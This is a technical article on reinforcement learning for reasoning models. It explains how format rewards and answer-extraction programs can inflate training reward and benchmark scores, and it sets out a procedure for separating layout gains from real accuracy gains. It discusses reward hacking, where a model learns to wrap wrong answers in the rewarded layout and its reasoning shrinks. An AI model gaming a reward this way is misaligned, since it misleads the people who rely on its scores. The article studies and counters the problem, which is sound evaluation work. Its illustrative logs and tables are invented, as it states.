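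With GDPO, the format function should return 1 or 0, and the weight should multiply the normalised advantage. A format weight of 0.1 to 0.25 is a more cautious start than equal weights, although no published comparison has tested that range for tags under GDPO. All the format rules should go into a single reward, because four separately normalised tag rewards could together count up to four times as much as one. Once most outputs comply, a strict pass-or-fail score is also safer than partial credit, because GDPO then penalises a small shortfall in one output as heavily as a complete failure.

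## Measuring whether training improved answers or only their layout

The main plot of a training run usually shows the total reward, which can rise while the model's answers hardly improve. Logging the format and correctness rewards separately is enough to catch this during training. It is harder to work out afterwards how much of a benchmark gain came from layout, because the benchmark's scoring program may give higher scores to answers in the layout the model has learned.

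### What to log during a run

At each training step, a designer should record:

- the average correctness reward and the average format reward, before multiplying by the format weight
- the share of outputs in each of the four outcomes
- the share of formatted outputs that are correct
- the median length of the text inside the think tags

The log below is invented. It assumes R1-Zero's reward, with a format weight of 1, and a parser that can read an answer outside the tags.

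| | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Correctness reward | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Format reward | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Correct, formatted | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| Correct, not formatted | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Wrong, formatted | 18% | 48% | 67% |
| Wrong, not formatted | 62% | 31% | 11% |
| Correct among formatted outputs | 40% | 26% | 24% |
| Median tokens inside the think tags | 310 | 220 | 90 |

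The total reward more than doubles, but format accounts for 0.58 of the 0.60 rise. The model has mostly learned to put its wrong answers in tags. Wrong answers without the layout fall from 62% of outputs to 11%, while wrong answers with it rise from 18% to 67%.

Overall accuracy rises by only 2 points, much less than the 9-point rise in the row for correct, formatted outputs, because correct answers without the layout fall by 7 points over the same period.

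Correctness among formatted outputs falls from 40% to 24%, but the model did not necessarily get worse. At the start, the few outputs with the right layout may have come mainly from easy problems, whereas by step 200 they come from nearly all the problems. This figure is more useful once the format reward has levelled off. If the figure is still falling at that point, the model is probably losing accuracy.

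The shrinking think blocks are more worrying. Correctness has not dropped so far, but the model may be guessing instead of reasoning, which would leave little reasoning for later training to improve.

A smaller weight makes the total less misleading but doesn't solve the problem. With *w* = 0.1, the total in this log would rise from 0.23 to 0.31, and format would still account for about three quarters of the increase. Computing the same figures on a fixed set of held-out problems every 50 steps or so also helps, because the mix of training problems changes from step to step.

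### Training on the format reward alone

Researchers can see from a training log whether layout improved while correctness didn't. When both improve, the log isn't enough to determine how much of the gain in accuracy the layout caused. One way to find out is to train a second copy of the model on the format reward alone and measure how much its accuracy rises.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics, with a format reward alone. They gave a reward of 1 to any response containing at least one non-empty box, whatever was in it. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 13.8 points from 49.4%. A correctness reward raised it by 29.1 points, so the format reward produced a little under half of that gain.

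That fraction depends on when it is measured. In a breakdown in the same paper, the format run is at 71.4% after 150 steps and the correctness run is at 78.2%, which would mean that the format reward had recovered about three quarters of the gain by then. The format run evidently lost accuracy later. An earlier version of the paper also listed the format run's gain as 16.4 points, so "about half" is a rough figure.

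*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* includes a similar control. Its main result is that training on a single well-chosen problem can improve a model about as much as training on 1,209 problems. To find out how much of the improvement was only better formatting, the researchers also trained on all 1,209 problems with a reward of 1 whenever the program could parse a final answer, right or wrong. The table compares that run with one on the same problems that rewarded only correctness. The last column is the format run's gain divided by the correctness run's.

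| Model | Test | Before (%) | Format reward only (%) | Correctness reward only (%) | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 73.6 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average of six | 17.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 51.0 | 65.8 | 78.6 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of six | 22.4 | 34.3 | 42.8 | 58% |

The two papers report similar results for the 7B model, which both tested, with the format reward recovering 47% of the MATH500 gain in one and 54% in the other. The much higher figure of 77% is for the 1.5B model. The table also uses the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which makes a run that peaks early and then declines look better than its final checkpoint would.

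### What the format reward changed

The 1.5B model boxed an answer in 60% of its MATH500 responses before training and in 94% after training on format alone. For a run trained on the correctness of a single problem, the researchers checked whether the model had already been solving the problems without boxing its answers. They had a second model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not. By that measure, accuracy still rose from 35.8% to 74.6%, almost the same as the rise from 36.0% to 74.0% measured by the ordinary scoring program, which looks for a box.

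When the untrained model gave no boxed answer, it had therefore usually not written an answer anywhere in its text. In one published example, it repeated the word "Highlight" until it reached its length limit. In learning to produce a box, the model seems to have learned to finish its solutions, which is an improvement for anyone using it but may involve no new mathematical ability.

Training on correctness improved more than the layout of answers. After training on the single problem, the model boxed its answer in 97% of MATH500 responses with the correctness reward and 96% with the format reward, but its accuracy was 72.8% with the correctness reward and 65.4% with the format reward.

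As a further control, the researchers trained the 1.5B model for 20 steps with no reward, using only an entropy bonus, which encourages more varied outputs. Its MATH500 score rose to 63.4%, nearly as high as with the format reward. They suspect that this training also corrected the format. The model averaged 25.0% across six benchmarks, compared with 28.7% with the format reward, so the format reward did add something. But almost any small disturbance to this particular model may produce part of the format reward's apparent effect.

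Shao and colleagues found that format-only training also made the 7B model write Python code more often. The share of its MATH500 responses containing code rose from 65% to 93% after 150 steps, although the model could not run the code and had to make up the output. Before training, responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. On the 152 problems where the model switched from plain language to code, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 78.3%, which accounts for about three quarters of the net gain.

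They then gave the format reward only to boxed responses that didn't contain the word "python", and the model stopped improving. This suggests that the box itself contributed little, but the evidence is limited because the new condition also pushed the model away from its most accurate method, writing code. That loss could have cancelled out a benefit from better formatting. A correctness reward with the same ban on Python still improved the model.

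### Competing explanations

Training with a reward that ignores correctness could still produce a gain through better formatting, pretrained habits or leaked test problems. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes.

The main evidence for the role of pretrained habits is that model families respond differently to the format reward. Shao and colleagues repeated their experiments on eight more models. The format reward clearly helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with the correctness reward. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version, got worse with the format reward. It wrote Python in 98% of its responses and was right 21% of the time when it did, compared with 40% when it didn't. When the format reward excluded responses with Python, the model's accuracy rose by 8.9 points. So rewarding boxed answers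 can strengthen habits that raise accuracy in some models and lower it in others.

Leaked test problems are another possibility, because MATH500 had been public for some time before Alibaba released these models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found substantial contamination of Qwen-Math with MATH500 problems. Any training that makes such a model more confident could raise its score by bringing out memorised answers.

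The one-example experiments offer a rough test, because the 2025 AIME was written after the 2024 one and is less likely to have been in the training text. For the 7B model, the format reward raised the 2024 score from 12.1% to 24.2%, close to the 25.8% reached with the correctness reward. The 2025 score stayed at 6.7% with the format reward but rose to 14.6% with the correctness reward. I would expect this pattern if the 2024 gain depended partly on memorization. But each exam has only 30 problems, and the 1.5B model doesn't show the same contrast, so I would treat the result as a hint.

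Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination alone doesn't explain the gains from random rewards, which are unrelated to the response. They report such gains in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math. They also cite a study in which training on random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

Random rewards contain no information about which outputs are better, so any gains from training on them need another explanation. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* proposes GRPO's clipping, which can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. Chen and colleagues dispute this, arguing that clipping makes outputs more predictable but provides no useful learning signal, and that more predictable outputs aren't necessarily more accurate.

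This part of the dispute matters less for format rewards because they do contain information. They favour outputs that reach a final answer over outputs that run on until the length limit, and this preference would help a model with or without contamination. The main consequence for a designer is that a format-only result from Qwen2.5-Math can't replace a control run on another model.

### The same answers in a new place

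Some models already state their answers before training, but not in the format the scoring program checks. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much this inflates the apparent gains of released models. In one example, a base model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the version trained by reinforcement learning ends with B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

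Lyu's method is to score the same stored outputs with two answer extractors, the programs that find an answer in a text. One comes from public evaluation or training code. The other, the fixed extractor, accepts an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or in a few other standard places. If it finds none, the answer counts as wrong. The gain in accuracy from the base model to the trained model is $g_{\text{rep}}$ according to the public extractor and $g_{\text{fix}}$ according to the fixed one. The difference is the format gain, and dividing it by the reported gain gives the format share:

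$$D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{D}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

In the invented log above, if the parser reads only answers inside the tags, measured accuracy rises from 12% to 21%, or 9 points. With a more lenient parser, it rises from 20% to 22%, or 2 points. The format gain is therefore 7 points, and the format share is 78%. A designer using only the strict parser would see correctness rise by three quarters, with no sign that most of the gain came from formatting.

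Lyu applied the method to four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a successor trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu tested them on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and school science. Because these tests are outside the training domain, researchers often interpret a gain on them as a sign that reasoning skills have transferred.

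The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors but only 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The format share was therefore 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. Among responses with a readable answer, 29.5% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 66.9% of those from the trained models.

Three of the four trained models come from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, whose main recipe had no format reward. These models still learned a layout from training on correctness, and they also used it on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. So a designer who leaves out the format reward still has to check whether some of the improvement comes from format.

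By contrast, the format gain was close to zero on two free-form mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On both, 96% to 97% of the readable answers were in boxes before and after training, so extractors that read the last box found almost the same gain as the fixed extractor. This agrees with the QwQ-32B check, where scoring answers outside the box made little difference on MATH500. Lyu can't say whether the multiple-choice result depends on the answer type or the unfamiliar subjects, because the other benchmarks didn't give stable estimates.

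#### How stable the 82% is

Lyu varied the method in several ways:

| Condition | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result, four 7B pairs | 82% |
| Language models read the answers instead of the fixed extractor | 77% |
| Only the prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| Only the prompt with no added format request | 86% |
| All comparisons with a non-zero gain, including unclear ones | 75% |
| Only the public extractor that also looks for letters in the text | 56% |
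| One 7B pair on MMLU, with a different prompt | 31% |
| One 32B pair | 2% |

The independent readers were Claude models, and no person read the responses. Each reader was given a question and one response but not told which model had written it. The readers agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which it found an answer. They also found answers the extractor had missed, and these were more often right for the trained models, which is why the readers' figure is lower. The sample of 2,720 responses was too small to establish whether the difference between 77% and 82% is real.

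Results for single tests vary much more with the extractor. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the measured gain was 30.6 points with two extractors that read only boxed answers, 1.0 with one that also accepts letters in the text, and −1.8 with one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:". The fixed extractor gave a gain of 9.8, which was probably still too high because it missed many base-model answers written as a full option on a separate line. In a sample of 80 of these questions, the readers found both models equally accurate, at 90%.

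The 32B pair was Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO algorithm. Its format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%, so nearly all of its gain was in the answers. The base model already boxed almost every answer when the prompt asked for it, and the trained model rarely used a box when the prompt didn't, so the two models differed little in where they put their answers. Since this is a single pair with a different training recipe, it is unclear whether the low share is due to size.

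Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts and applied some extractors to tests their developers hadn't used them on, so the 82% doesn't estimate how much the published *SimpleRL-Zoo* scores are inflated. But the same problem could affect many published results. In Lyu's survey of 18 recent releases, at least 13 of 17 multiple-choice results outside the training domain relied on a program to extract answers from text.

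#### When the base model gives no answer

The 31% in the table comes from a pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which illustrates a limit of the format share. Accuracy rose by 18.0 points with the public extractor and 12.4 points with the fixed one. Even the 12.4-point gain may not reflect better answers, because the fixed extractor could read an answer in only 54.8% of the base model's responses, compared with 75.8% of the trained model's. Among the responses it could read, accuracy was 55.8% before training and 56.7% after.

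These figures allow a rough division of the 18.0 points:

- 5.6 points came from moving answers to where the public extractor looks. This is the format gain.
- 11.7 points came from giving a readable answer more often, which is the 21-point rise in readable responses multiplied by the original accuracy of 55.8%.
- 0.7 points came from higher accuracy among the readable answers.

The last two figures are approximate because the two models may have answered different questions. Still, they show why a low format share doesn't prove a model reasons better. It can also mean the model has learned to finish its responses, as the 1.5B model did on MATH500. Finishing counted as part of the formatting effect in the format-only run there, but it counts as a gain in answers under Lyu's fixed extractor. The two methods can therefore give very different results for the same model without contradicting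 each other.

### A procedure for separating the two gains

The steps below require a base model, a trained model and a set of problems that were in neither model's training data. The first step uses the fewest resources.

1. **Save every output in full.** Run both models on the same problems with the same prompt and length limit. Keep the text as well as the scores, so that rescoring doesn't require generating anything again.

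2. **Score the outputs with a second extractor.** It should accept an answer in any reasonable place and apply the same rules to both models. Report the format gain along with the share of each model's outputs in which the extractor found an answer. An extractor that guesses can be worse than one that gives up. On one set of Lyu's outputs, a looser extractor found an answer in 80.4% of the base model's responses and 99.8% of the trained model's, which lowered the format share from 88% to 55%. Reading 50 responses from each model by hand is a useful check.

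3. **Check how the program compares answers.** Even after finding the right text, it may reject a correct answer because of notation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such programs, cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. If training moves a model towards the accepted notation, its score rises for that reason alone.

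4. **Give the base model a good prompt.** Try several on a separate set of problems, including one with worked examples, and use the best for the final comparison. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in a 2025 essay on the baselines in reinforcement learning papers that a trained model should at least beat the base model with such prompting, since it costs nothing.

5. **Train a control on the format reward alone.** Use the same base model, problems and settings, and set the correctness reward to zero. The run can often be short, since Shao and colleagues saw most of their rewards take effect within 50 steps. Compare the runs at several checkpoints, because the format run may peak early.

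The fourth step can change the conclusion. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its MATH500 accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, about as much as 300 steps of format-only training did. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original experiments, reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt unrelated to the questions. In the one-example experiments, putting the worked example in the prompt raised the same model's accuracy to 75.4%, only about four points below the result of training on that example.

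However, the standard prompt may not be a good one. Prompting the 7B model with four official examples from the Qwen developers raised its MATH500 score to only 59.2% and slightly lowered its average across six benchmarks.

The made-up results below show one model scored with a strict extractor, which reads only the text inside the answer tags, and a lenient one, which accepts an answer anywhere in the output.

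| Model | Strict extractor (%) | Lenient extractor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, training prompt | 30 | 41 |
| Base model, best prompt | 44 | 46 |
| Trained on format only | 45 | 47 |
| Trained on correctness and format | 56 | 57 |

With the strict extractor, the trained model gains 26 points over the base model. With the lenient one it gains 16, so the format gain is 10 points. The lenient gain falls to 11 points when compared with the best prompt and to 10 when compared with the format-only run. About 10 of the original 26 points therefore depend on training with the correctness reward. If the fully trained model had scored 48% with the lenient extractor, a better prompt would have nearly matched it without any training.

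To find out whether the format reward was needed, which this comparison doesn't show, the designer has to train another copy with the correctness reward alone and score it with both extractors. If that copy matches the full run on both, the format reward made no difference to the final model. If it matches only on the lenient extractor, the format reward improved only the layout, not the answers, which may be all the designer wanted.

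Confirming a small difference requires repeated training runs. When two independent scores are near 50% on a 500-problem benchmark, the difference between them has a 95% margin of about ±6 points from sampling error alone. Comparing the models problem by problem usually narrows that margin, but it doesn't capture the variation between training runs. In the invented table, the 10-point advantage over the format-only run would probably persist in repeated runs, but the 1-point difference between format-only training and the best prompt could easily be noise.
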